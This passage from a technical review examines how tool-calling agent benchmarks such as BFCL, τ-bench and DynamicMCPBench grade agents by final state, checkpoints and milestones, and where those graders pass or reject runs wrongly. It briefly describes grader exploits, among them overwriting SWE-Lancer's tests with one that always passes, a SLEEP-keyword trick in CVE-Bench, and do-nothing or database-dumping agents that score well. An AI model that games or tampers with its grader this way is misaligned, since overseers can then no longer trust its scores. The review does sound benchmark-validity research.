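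An agent that guesses a company places the order in the simulator, but the guess affects the verdict only through the state it leaves behind. An agent that asks for the name gets no credit, and the user doesn't respond to the question. The user's lines are fixed, and the next one supplies the name whether or not the agent asked. If the agent then asks for confirmation before buying, it fails the whole conversation because it makes no call on a turn where the reference has one. BFCL's developers once checked the turn with missing information, but they removed the check eight days later.

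Liu and Han measured the decision that the checker skips by pairing each incomplete request with its complete version from elsewhere in the benchmark. A model should make a call that changes data when the request is complete and hold back when information is missing. Each model's score is the average of its success rates on the two versions, so a model that always acts or never acts gets 50%. GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models on 223 pairs, with 80.7%. Its official BFCL score on the same incomplete conversations was 32.7%, sixth of the seven.

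They then added one line to GPT-5.4's prompt telling it not to ask questions. Its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its decisions did not measurably improve. A model can therefore score higher in these BFCL categories by acting more readily, whether or not acting is appropriate.

This helps to explain some odd rankings. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs of November 2026, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.1% over the four categories, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 49.1%. Small differences in software also affect scores. Phi-4-mini scored zero in every category because the program reading its output never recognised a tool call. Liu and Han cite a case in which changing only the software serving a model moved its BFCL score from 0.00 to 0.96.

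### τ-bench: the database and the reply

τ-bench compares the database once, when the conversation is over, and it also looks at what the agent told the customer. Each run gets a reward

r = r_action × r_output,

in which both factors are 0 or 1. The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required piece of text. Multiplying them means that a run passes only if it satisfies both.

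In one task by Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must register the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right card, and make no other change. Its replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64". It may look up any information in any order and otherwise word its replies freely.

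Exact-match scoring works only if each task has a single correct final database. If the simulated customer's instructions did not name a payment method, the customer might choose a different card on each run, and a correct agent could produce a database that doesn't match the expected one. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never completed. People still exercise judgement under this method, but only when they write the task.

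With order 17 cancelled, order 18 pending and "40" as the required text, the five runs in the shop score as follows.

| Run | Orders correct | Reply contains "40" | State alone | State and refund figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| B | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| C | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| D | no | yes | fail | fail |
| E | yes | no | pass | fail |

The state comparison gives run B full marks, unlike any of the comparisons with run A's calls, and it rejects run D whatever the agent claims. The refund check then catches run E. Run C, where the agent briefly cancelled the wrong order, still passes both checks because neither covers how the agent got to the final state.

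Searching for text is a crude way to check a reply. Suppose the agent in run E had written, "Order 17 cost €40 and order 18 cost €25, so your refund is €65." The run would pass because the message contains "40", even though the customer would still expect too much money. A message saying the refund is *not* €40 would also pass. A stricter check could require the agent to give the refund in a separate field and compare only that field, but this makes the conversation less natural.

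Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, τ-bench's rules tell the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it registers a return, but the database looks the same if the agent skips this step. The tools enforce some rules themselves, such as by returning an error if the agent tries a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules are only in the written policy. The airline's baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The database comparison does catch a wrong number of bags.

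### Newer benchmarks and current scores

The 2024 scores on τ-bench, such as GPT-4o's 61% on the retail tasks, are now only of historical interest. Its successor, τ²-bench, keeps the two domains and adds telecom support. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and may have to change a phone setting, so the agent can no longer reach the correct state by itself and has to guide the customer to it.

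DeepSeek-V3.2's reported scores on τ²-bench are 63.8% for airline tasks, 81.1% for retail and 96.2% for telecom. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on the same tasks with the same success criteria but a different harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompt, formats its tool calls and handles errors. The scores fell to 40.0%, 45.6% and 85.1%.

The new harness lowered some scores and raised others. GPT-4.1-mini lost about 20 points each on the airline and retail tasks but rose from 48.9% to 69.3% on telecom. On the retail tasks of the original τ-bench, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, which reversed their order. An exact check on the final database therefore measures the model together with its harness, so two published scores are comparable only if the harness was the same.

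*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 25 settings, such as booking flights, hotels and cruises, with a language model playing the customer. Each model attempted each task three times. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed at least once (pass@3) and all three times (pass^3).

| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 61.33% | 41.14% |
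| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.67% | 34.48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.95% | 20.95% |

Gemma4-31B-IT had the best result of the twelve models, but it failed at least one attempt on about a third of the tasks it could pass. The low scores may partly reflect the passing rule, which is stricter than τ-bench's. A run must include every call in the reference with every parameter and reproduce every tool output exactly. Extra calls don't make a run fail, but skipping an unnecessary lookup in the reference does, so run B would fail.

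### What determinism secures

If the simulator and the comparison rule are both fixed, the same list of calls always gets the same verdict, and anyone with the code can confirm it. According to its instructions on PyPI, BFCL uses one command to generate a model's responses and another to score them. Researchers can therefore save the responses and score them under a different rule, as Kovalenko and Redchych did, without paying to run the model again.

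Scoring costs very little once the simulator exists, because the checker only executes ordinary code. Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 8,696 requests to get through BFCL's 800 conversations, at a cost of $2.75, and Kovalenko and Redchych estimate $193 for the same volume on Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures are entirely the cost of running the agent.

Building a simulator can take a lot of work, however. *τ-bench* uses deliberately simple databases and tools. For AppWorld, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) reports about 60,000 lines of code for the simulated apps and 40,000 for the benchmark, written over 14 months. That much work is reasonable for a benchmark that many laboratories share, but hard to justify for a company that wants to test one agent on one internal service.

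An agent also can't persuade a program that compares data to give it a better score. In run D, the agent says it has cancelled the order, but no wording of that message could change the result of the database comparison. However, the agent must not be able to tamper with the grader. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite files in it without the password. By replacing the tests with one that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

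### What still varies

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even if the simulator always gives the same trajectory the same verdict. Kovalenko and Redchych ran open models twice under conditions that turned out to make no difference, with almost no randomness in how the models chose their words. Between the two runs, 22 to 147 of the 800 verdicts changed, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, which had the most changes, 76 conversations went from fail to pass and 71 from pass to fail, so its average score only moved from 41.4% to 42.0%. An average over 800 conversations can thus be quite stable even when a single verdict is weak evidence of whether the agent would pass that task again.

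A simulated customer also adds variation. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested four agents on the same 100 scenarios with three different language models playing the user, and no agent's score changed by more than four percentage points. The effect could be larger in τ-bench, where the language model also decides what the user does next. In *TurnFlow*, a fixed set of rules decides that, and the model only interprets the agent's messages and words the replies.

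The simulator may contain randomness too. Liu and Lu took 71 failed runs of a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld and reran the recorded code. With the benchmark's declared settings, they reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the verdict in only 42 cases. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, the number rose to 68. Most of the mismatches came from login tokens, because the simulator draws their expiry times at random and prints them.

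The verdicts were much more stable than the details. The benchmark's own verdict and its counts of passed and failed tests matched in 70 of the 71 cases under either setting, and the remaining case ran out of computing time. In four cases, the phone app's data differed between the two settings, but the output and the verdict were the same. AppWorld tests only the requirements of the task, so differences elsewhere in the data need not affect the verdict. However, all 71 runs were failures, and a run can fail in many different ways, so the result is weaker evidence about whether successful runs would keep their verdicts.

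AppWorld is deterministic only if its "state" includes the position of the random-number generator. Liu and Lu showed this with two reconstructions whose database rows were identical. The same request for a password-reset code got the same reply in both, but the stored data then differed. When they set the generator to the same position first, the difference disappeared. This rarely matters to someone who only wants a pass or fail, but it matters more to a developer who replays half of a failed run and changes one step to see whether the agent would then have succeeded.

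### When the correct result is no change

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a third order, number 19, which has already shipped, and the shop's rules forbid cancelling shipped orders. A good agent looks up the order, sees that it has shipped and explains why it cannot help. The database should therefore end up unchanged. An agent that never replies and one that crashes on the first step also leave it unchanged, so a state comparison passes all three.

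This gap explains why a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench when Zhu and colleagues tested it. The agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks, and those 19 required no change to the database and no particular text in the reply. It scored 6% on the retail tasks, where such cases are rarer.

Repeating the attempts does not help, because an agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^k can only fall as k grows. Yao and colleagues designed pass^k to expose inconsistent agents, but here it makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

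Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent that replies to everything with the entire contents of the database, so its replies always contain any required text that comes from the database. This agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

Zhu and colleagues say that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%, which is the score an agent with no ability can get. A capable agent's score is not 38 points too high, because an agent that reads the fare rules and rightly refuses to change a ticket earns its pass. A real agent's score is too high by the share of tasks it passed by failing to act when it should have investigated and refused, and that share cannot be determined from the final database.

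BFCL closes this gap by failing any turn on which the reference has calls and the model makes none. Phi-4-mini had no recognised calls and scored zero. But the same rule also fails a model that stops to ask a sensible question. A grader that checks only the data can't distinguish a careful refusal from silence, or a useful question from a failure to act, so any rule it applies to inaction will misjudge some agents.

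### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found these problems while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use benchmarks. The checklist separates two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader's verdict shows whether the agent completed the task. A third part covers how a benchmark's developers report their results.

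They applied it in 2025 to ten widely used benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Most of them test programming or other computer work, and their graders vary, so the totals are not an error rate for state comparison. The developers may have fixed some of the faults since.

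Three of the ten benchmarks compare states. τ-bench checks the whole database, including the parts that should stay the same, but some of its tasks need no change, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on a desktop computer, check only the data relevant to the task, so an agent can do damage elsewhere and still pass. OSWorld also used live websites instead of a frozen simulator. When the sites changed their layout, 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section broke, and one leading agent's score came out 28 percentage points too low.

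The checklist's remedies for state comparison follow from these faults:

- The gold annotation should cover every final state that a successful run can reach.
- The comparison should include data that the agent ought to leave alone.
- The correct state should be complex enough that an agent cannot reach it by doing nothing or making a random change.

If the grader also searches the replies for required text, that text should be hard to guess, and an agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. The developers should reset the data between runs and keep the gold annotations out of the agent's reach. They should write a program that solves every task, to prove that the tasks are solvable and the grader accepts at least one solution to each.

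Applying the checklist can change scores a lot. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One of its attacks makes a database pause by sending it a `SLEEP` command. The grader searched the database log for that word, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This fault alone raised scores by 32.5%.

To make the request about order 19 harder to pass by accident, the shop's designers could require the reply to mention that the order has shipped. An empty reply would then fail, but an agent that printed the whole database might still pass. They could also give each agent two versions of the request, one with order 19 shipped and one with it still pending, and count a success only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that never acts would fail the pending version, and one that always cancels would fail the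 shipped version.

Under the checklist, developers should also report the score of a trivial agent next to those of real ones. Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, had included anything similar, the results of a plain search engine. When scoring compares states, developers can run this test in a few minutes by counting the tasks whose correct final data is the same as the starting data and whose reply needs no particular text.

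## Accepting alternative valid paths

Run B, in which the agent skips an unnecessary lookup, passes a comparison of final data but fails BFCL's extra condition on tool results. Both checks are deterministic, so a deterministic check can either accept or reject a correct run that departs from the benchmark's reference plan. Benchmark designers have to decide what makes two runs equally good, and then find a way to recognise correct runs they did not foresee.

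### When two paths are equivalent

Two paths can be equivalent in any of three senses:

- **Same final state:** starting from the same data, both paths leave the parts that the benchmark compares identical. In the notation used above, v(sₙ) = v(s′ₘ) for paths of n and m calls.
- **Same required effects:** both paths bring about everything the task demands, though they may differ in what else they do.
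- **Same information:** both paths give the agent every fact it needs, possibly from different tools.

The table compares four runs with run A. The required effect is cancelling order 17, and the necessary fact is the order's price. In this example, `cancel_order` returns only a confirmation.

| Run | Same calls as run A | Same final state | Order 17 cancelled | Price of order 17 obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
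| B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `cancel_order(17)` only | no | yes | yes | no |
| `list_orders`, `cancel_order(17)`, `cancel_order(18)` | no | no | yes | yes |

Run B is equivalent to run A in all three senses, even though its calls differ. In run E, the agent makes the same calls as in run A but misstates the refund. Matching run A's calls is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

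The last two runs show that a run can also satisfy one of the three senses without satisfying another. An agent that cancels order 17 straight away leaves the right data but has to guess the refund. An agent that cancels both orders produces the required effect but leaves the rest of the data wrong. Comparing final states suits tasks that change data. When a task only involves answering a question, a scorer can compare only the information and the reply.

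### Correct runs that BFCL rejects

In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool-calling system on BFCL and catalogued correct runs that the benchmark marked as failures. They call a failure a scoring artifact only if the run reached the same state by another valid route, differed only in formatting, or did necessary setup that the reference left out. A run still counts as a failure if the agent took an unrequested action that changed the data.

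In one example, a user wants to find a recently filed support ticket. The reference fetches ticket 1 directly, while the agent lists all the user's tickets, including ticket 1. The agent gets the same information, but its result is a list of tickets rather than a single ticket.

Another user asks for files in the folder `ResearchDocs` whose names contain "draft". The reference solution searches the folder from outside, while the agent moves into the folder and searches there. Both searches cover the same files, but the agent ends up in a different folder. If the user's next request depended on the old location, the paths would no longer be equivalent.

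In a third case, a user asked for a flight from Los Angeles to New York. The agent looked up the airport codes, checked the price, logged in to the travel service and booked the flight. The reference already contains the codes LAX and JFK and has no login. Looking up the codes is clearly legitimate, since the user gave only city names. The login is more debatable because the user had also supplied an access token, so reviewers could consider it necessary setup or an unrequested action, depending on how they read the request.

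Bhat and colleagues also list a failed run in which the agent checked its login status before posting the right tweet. BFCL's checker tolerates extra calls, so a small difference in the stored text is more likely to have caused the failure than the status check.

Three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failed runs and correcting the scores. The corrections raised the BFCL scores of models working with the Forethought system by 14.5 to 26 points, and those of models working alone by 5 to 18.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought rose from 73.0% to 91.5% and overtook Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, which rose from 77.0% to 85.5%.

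The examples show that BFCL rejects some valid paths, but the correction totals are weaker evidence of how many. The annotators reviewed only failures, so their corrections could raise a score but never lower it. Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the annotators were independent of the system's development, and no outsider has audited the labels.

BFCL's error labels do not help separate the two kinds of failure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 BFCL conversations, 25 of which had failed. BFCL labelled 20 of the failures as state mismatches, a label that covered both agents that had left out a required action and agents whose data differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the task.

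### Scoring only the outcome

The simplest way to accept alternative paths is to ignore the path and compare only the final data, the final answer, or both with the gold annotation, as τ-bench does.

This makes the score depend entirely on the stored result. In a τ²-bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct state and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining bookings. It failed because the grader searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, so a correct answer would have failed whatever path the agent took.

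Stored answers also go out of date when a task depends on live information, such as today's share price. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on live services and asked people to check it. The reviewers considered 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Grading final answers against these references would therefore have penalised correct agents on roughly one task in five.

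An outcome check is also little help in diagnosing failures. An agent that fails on the last of nine steps gets the same zero as one that never starts. To tell the two agents apart, a grader needs some description of the valid paths.

### Listing every valid path

If the tools are simple enough, a program can work out every valid path in advance. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 327 retail tasks. It defines 56 datatypes, such as an order ID or a refund status. Each tool takes a fixed set of input datatypes and returns a value of one output datatype, which it looks up in a stored record.

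The state s is the set of datatypes that the agent has obtained so far. A tool t is callable if its inputs are all in s, and calling it leads to the state

s′ = s ∪ out(t),

where out(t) is the tool's output. A task gives the agent some datatypes at the start and names a target. A sequence of calls solves the task if every tool is callable when its turn comes and the last state contains the target. Drawing each state as a point and each call as an arrow gives the task's state graph.

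As an illustration, Liu and colleagues use a path from a user ID to an order ID, then to a return request and finally to a refund status. Suppose there is also a second route through the payment:

| Tool | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | user ID | order ID |
| `find_return` | order ID | return ID |
| `refund_by_return` | return ID | refund status |
| `find_payment` | order ID | payment ID |
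| `find_email` | user ID | email address |
| `refund_by_payment` | payment ID, email address | refund status |

The program searches backwards from the refund status, which two tools return. One of them, `refund_by_return`, needs a return ID from `find_return`. `find_return` needs an order ID from `find_order`, which needs only the user ID that the agent already has. These three tools form one sufficient set. Starting from `refund_by_payment` instead gives a set of four: `find_order`, `find_payment`, `find_email` and `refund_by_payment`.

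The program discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set, and then lists every workable order of the sets that remain:

1. `find_order`, `find_return`, `refund_by_return`
2. `find_order`, `find_payment`, `find_email`, `refund_by_payment`
3. `find_order`, `find_email`, `find_payment`, `refund_by_payment`
4. `find_email`, `find_order`, `find_payment`, `refund_by_payment`

These four sequences are the only valid paths without extra calls. The benchmark's real tasks are longer because Liu and colleagues kept only those whose shortest solution has at least five calls.

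An agent doesn't have to follow one of the listed sequences to pass. If it called `find_payment`, changed its mind and finished through the return request, its calls would match none of the four, but it would still have the refund status. The list serves to prove that a task is solvable and to analyse runs, while the pass or fail depends on two checks of the final answer:

- **Matching:** the program converts the agent's answer and the correct one to lower case, removes quotation marks and simple formatting, and collapses repeated spaces. The correct answer must then appear somewhere in the agent's answer.
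- **Grounding:** the agent must have obtained the target datatype through valid tool calls. A lucky guess fails even if the text is right.

The grounding check is stricter than τ-bench's search for required text, but the matching check has the same weakness as that search. It would accept the reply "not refunded" because that reply contains the correct answer, "refunded".

Enumeration works here because calls only add information. In the shop, an agent can cancel an order, reinstate it and cancel it again any number of times, so infinitely many paths reach the right state. Excluding paths with surplus calls would make the set finite, but it would also exclude run A, the reference plan, because run B does the job with fewer tools. Differences in order add still more paths, since five independent calls can come in 120 different orders. For a service whose tools change data, describing what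 valid paths have in common is usually more practical than listing them all.

### What happens when a path is blocked

Because Liu and colleagues have a complete list of valid paths, they can disable tools on some of them, knowing that at least one path remains, and see whether the agent finds it. A benchmark with a single reference plan could not score this test, because an agent that works around a disabled tool has to depart from any plan that uses it.

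The benchmark has 1,665 tools. Of these, 185 work properly, 925 are unreliable copies with the problem stated in their descriptions, and 555 are replacements used in the blocking test. The agent searches for tools in ordinary words, sees at most 30 results per search and has 100 turns per task. When a search would return a disabled tool, the agent sees replacements instead. Some replacements return an error, some return a wrong value without warning, and some have a similar name but do a different job.

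Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 77.06%, and GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of tasks. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when the experimenters left only one valid path, and to 11.36% when that path was the longest one available. These scores date from June 2026 and may not hold for newer models.

The fall to 11.36% does not measure replanning alone, because a longer path also gives the models more chances to make ordinary mistakes. But other results suggest that the models adapt poorly. The four models that Liu and colleagues analysed never passed a replacement tool's error message on to a later call, but when the tool returned a wrong value without warning, they used that value in a later call 42.2% of the time. Most models' accuracy rose by less than five points when they were told to keep exploring each time they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per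 task.

The list of paths also helps locate where a failed run went wrong. A progress call is a tool call that produces a new value needed on at least one valid path. In the refund example, an agent that calls `find_order`, `find_payment` and then `find_return` makes three progress calls, although no single path contains all three. A comparison with the first sequence would count `find_payment` as an error.

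In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures in the unblocked test, the agent made some progress, then made a call that did not help, and never made progress again. Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward.

A count of progress calls can still make an indecisive agent look better than it is. An agent that called `find_order`, `find_return`, `find_payment` and `find_email` would have made four progress calls without learning the refund status, although one more call would have completed either route. Progress calls are therefore more useful for analyzing failures than for deciding whether a run passes.

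### Milestones and forbidden events

A benchmark can list the events that every correct run should contain, rather than whole paths. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) calls these events milestones, and events that must not happen minefields. It has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, mostly for jobs that a phone assistant might do.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

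1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows with no loops. An arrow means one milestone must come before another, and milestones with no path of arrows between them can come in either order. An agent may therefore look up the contact first or turn on the service first. It may also try to send the message, get a connection error, turn on the service and try again, because failed attempts don't lower the score.

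To score a run, the program compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation and gives the pair a similarity from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns in the way that gives the highest average without breaking the required order:

score₊ = max_f (1/m) Σᵢ sim(i, f(i)),

where m is the number of milestones and f(i) is the turn assigned to milestone i. If three milestones match perfectly and the text of the message gets 0.8, the score is 0.95. If any minefield matches a turn, even partly, the final score is 0.

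Minefields are mainly for tasks that the agent cannot complete. In one example, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the interval between two times. Since no argument could have been correct, the scenario lists that call as a minefield, and the run scored 0.

The range of paths a milestone accepts depends on what it describes. Milestones 1 and 4 describe data, so any route to that data satisfies them, while milestones 2 and 3 name particular tools. If the agent found the phone number in an old message instead of the contact list, it would miss milestone 2 and score at most 0.75, even if it sent the right text to the right person.

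For the shop, the milestones could be that order 17's price appears in a tool result, order 17 becomes cancelled, and the reply gives the refund as €40. Cancelling order 18 could be a minefield. Runs A and B would then score 1, and run C would score 0 because the agent briefly cancelled the wrong order. Runs D and E would each score 2/3 because each misses one milestone. That score is generous for run D, where the agent told the customer about a cancellation that never happened. Averaging milestones is useful for comparing models, but a shop that needs a pass-or-fail result should require every milestone.

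Someone also has to write the milestones. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote each scenario and another tested it by playing the agent. This process takes less work than listing every valid path, but the second expert can find a missing alternative only if they happen to take it.

### Checkpoints with interchangeable tools

DynamicMCPBench automates the writing of requirements and, unlike ToolSandbox, lets one requirement name several tools. Its tasks use 121 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A language model invents a realistic goal, and an agent pursues it on the live servers. If the agent succeeds, another model turns the record of its run into a list of requirements, which Kamiński and colleagues call checkpoints.

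A tool-effect checkpoint requires a successful call to any one of a set of interchangeable tools, sometimes with particular arguments. A value-produced checkpoint requires certain text in a tool result or in the final message. A task may also have minefields and a partial order. The partial order fixes the order of two effects only if one depends on the other. A run passes if it satisfies every checkpoint, follows the partial order and triggers no minefield; otherwise it gets no credit.

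One task asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, with the latest information on their shares, quarterly earnings and a year of prices. It has five tool-effect checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Accepted tools | Required arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | `get_tickers_info` | all three companies |
| Earnings | `get_earnings` | quarterly |
| Price history | `download` or `get_price_history` | one year |
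| Balance sheet | `get_financials` | yearly balance sheet |
| Income statement | `get_financials` | yearly income statement |

A sixth checkpoint searches the final message for the company names and a few words such as "earnings", but does not check any figures. The task has no partial order, so the agent can collect the data in any sequence.

The price-history checkpoint shows the advantage of accepting a set of tools, since either tool returns the same data. The last two rows show how the reference run can still narrow the choice. The user asked about the companies' financial health and never mentioned yearly income statements, but these became a requirement because the original agent happened to consult them. An agent that judged financial health from other figures would fail.

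The same thing could happen in the shop. A good set of checkpoints would require one call to either `list_orders` or `read_order(17)`, and a call to `cancel_order(17)`, so run B would pass. But if the model that wrote the checkpoints turned run A's two lookups into separate requirements, run B would fail, as it does under exact matching.

Kamiński and colleagues report that 15.5% of the benchmark's 4,651 tool-effect checkpoints accept two or more tools, with a maximum of twelve. The other 84.5% accept only one, which is harmless where no other tool has the same effect, but nobody has measured how often that is true. In a hand check of 100 tasks, the researchers found all 67 listed alternatives interchangeable with the tool in the reference run, but they did not look for alternatives missing from the lists. They also found that 261 of 264 checkpoints rested on a successful call, and they judged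 all 261 to be necessary. Because they did the check themselves and knew what they were checking, it is weak evidence on a matter as open to interpretation as the income statements.

A grader that omits valid alternatives will wrongly reject a larger share of correct runs in longer tasks. If each checkpoint had a 5% chance of rejecting a valid choice, independently of the others, a task with ten checkpoints would reject about 40% of correct runs. In tests of 24 models, the share of tasks that agents completed on all three attempts fell from 39% for chains of one or two tools to 13% for chains of five or more. Most of that decline may be due to agents making more mistakes on longer chains, but some could come from graders rejecting valid paths.

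### How a simulator can close off paths

A grader that accepts alternative paths is of little use if the simulator does not let the agent take them. The simulator has to return a meaningful result for every call on such a path, including calls that are not in the reference plan.

SLATE, the online-shopping benchmark in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, uses the lookup table described earlier, so a call with no matching entry returns nothing useful. The table allows for differences in how an agent writes the arguments, such as a date in another format. The paper presents SLATE as accepting diverse valid trajectories because it checks the final result, not the sequence of calls.

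That description is only partly right. An agent could complete run B with a table made from run A, since run B makes two of the same three calls. The agent could also reorder independent calls or add harmless ones. However, if the shop had another tool, `find_order`, that returned the same details as `read_order`, an agent that called it in the simulator would get nothing useful back. SLATE has 1,000 tools, but its plans use only 253 of them, so the other 747 can never return anything useful. The grader would accept a path through those tools, but no agent can complete one in the simulator.

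DynamicMCPBench has a similar limit. During scoring, the program replays results from the reference run instead of letting agents contact the live servers. An agent gets a recorded result if its call is similar enough to a recorded call. Any other call returns an error, so a route that the reference run never took fails. But if the similarity rule is loose, a call with a slightly wrong argument may get the result meant for the right one.

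Replay also limits which of the interchangeable tools an agent can use. Under the benchmark's rules, an alternative works during replay only if the reference run used it. In the share-price task, the reference run called `download` but not `get_price_history`, so an agent that called `get_price_history` would apparently get an error, even though the checkpoint lists that tool. The 15.5% of checkpoints with several tools therefore overstates how much choice agents have in the published tests.

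Kamiński and colleagues accept this limit because live services change. They repeated 246 of their reference runs on the live servers, and only 33% of the effects from completed calls were identical. Nearly all the other calls still worked but returned something different. Results from developer tools stayed the same 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. So an agent's score on live servers would depend on when it was tested and on the subjects of its tasks.

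The choice of simulator involves a trade between repeatability, freedom of path and the work of building it:

| Source of tool results | Repeatable | Accepts calls absent from the reference | Work to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | no | yes | little |
| Replay of a recorded run | yes | only close variants | little |
| Lookup table, as in SLATE | yes | only rewordings of stored calls | moderate |
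| Programmed simulator, as in τ-bench | yes | yes | a program for every tool |

A programmed simulator gives repeatable results and lets the agent choose its own path, because it calculates the result of any valid call. Methods that take little work to build offer only one of these. PlanBench-XL gets much of the same benefit with less work because its tools all look up values in complete records. One general program can therefore run them all, and every valid path leads to the same answer. This works only when a task consists of lookups.

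### How often the checkpoints reject correct runs

Kamiński and colleagues asked annotators to review all 750 results of one model, Qwen3.6-35B. Some results had more than one reviewer, which gave 975 judgments:

| | Reviewer passed the run | Reviewer failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed the run | 488 | 26 |
| Grader failed the run | 230 | 231 |

The reviewers agreed with 74% of the grader's verdicts overall, including about 95% of its passes but only half of its failures. The grader passed 53% of the runs, while the reviewers passed 74%, so the published scores are probably well below what agents achieved. An optional language-model judge could have reversed some of the failures, but the researchers left it off for every reported score.

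The grader passed the run in 26 (about 10%) of the 257 judgments where a reviewer failed it. These counts support a weaker claim than Kamiński and colleagues' conclusion that the grader almost never scores a wrong run as correct. The 95% figure looks better partly because most of the runs were good.

The paper's summary also cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but that figure measures how much the annotators agreed with each other about the grader. Cohen's kappa between the grader and the reviewers, calculated from the table, is 0.46.

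Some of the 230 false fails have causes other than alternative paths. Some tasks referred to a file or database table that did not exist when the agent ran, and an agent could fail for asking a sensible question. Other tasks had faulty requirements. When the researchers scored each reference run against the checkpoints derived from it, the run failed to satisfy them in 104 of the 750 tasks. The team had written these tasks before it began enforcing this check. Excluding them raised every model's score by about six points and did not change the ranking.

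Alternative paths could still affect the ranking in ways this correction would not reveal. The reviewers examined only one model, so the study cannot show whether the grader rejects correct runs equally often for all 24 models. A model that tends to choose the same tools as the reference agents would have fewer correct runs rejected than an equally capable model that tends to choose different ones.

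## Violations that a correct final state hides

A grader that checks only the outcome accepts alternative paths, but it also accepts some runs in which the agent did something wrong along the way. In run C, for example, the agent briefly cancels an order that the customer never mentioned, yet the run still passes a comparison of the final data.

A correct final state can hide four kinds of fault. For the examples below, suppose the shop has two rules: the agent must look up an order's price before cancelling it, and must ask the customer to confirm the cancellation.

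| Fault | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Unrequested side effect | In run C, the agent cancels order 18 and reinstates it. |
| Broken rule | The agent cancels order 17 without looking up its price, then guesses the refund correctly. |
| Missing confirmation | The agent cancels order 17 without asking the customer first. |
| False statement | In run E, the agent promises a refund of €65 instead of €40. |

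Several research groups measured these faults in 2026, but they used different benchmarks and definitions of a fault, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Working out what each call does

To count side effects, a grader needs a list of the calls that have them. The descriptions that BFCL gives the model for its 128 functions never mention that a call deletes data, sends a message or spends money. For CAREFUL-Bench, which adds a layer of scoring to BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Kovalenko and Redchych ran every function in BFCL's own simulators and compared the state before and after each call.

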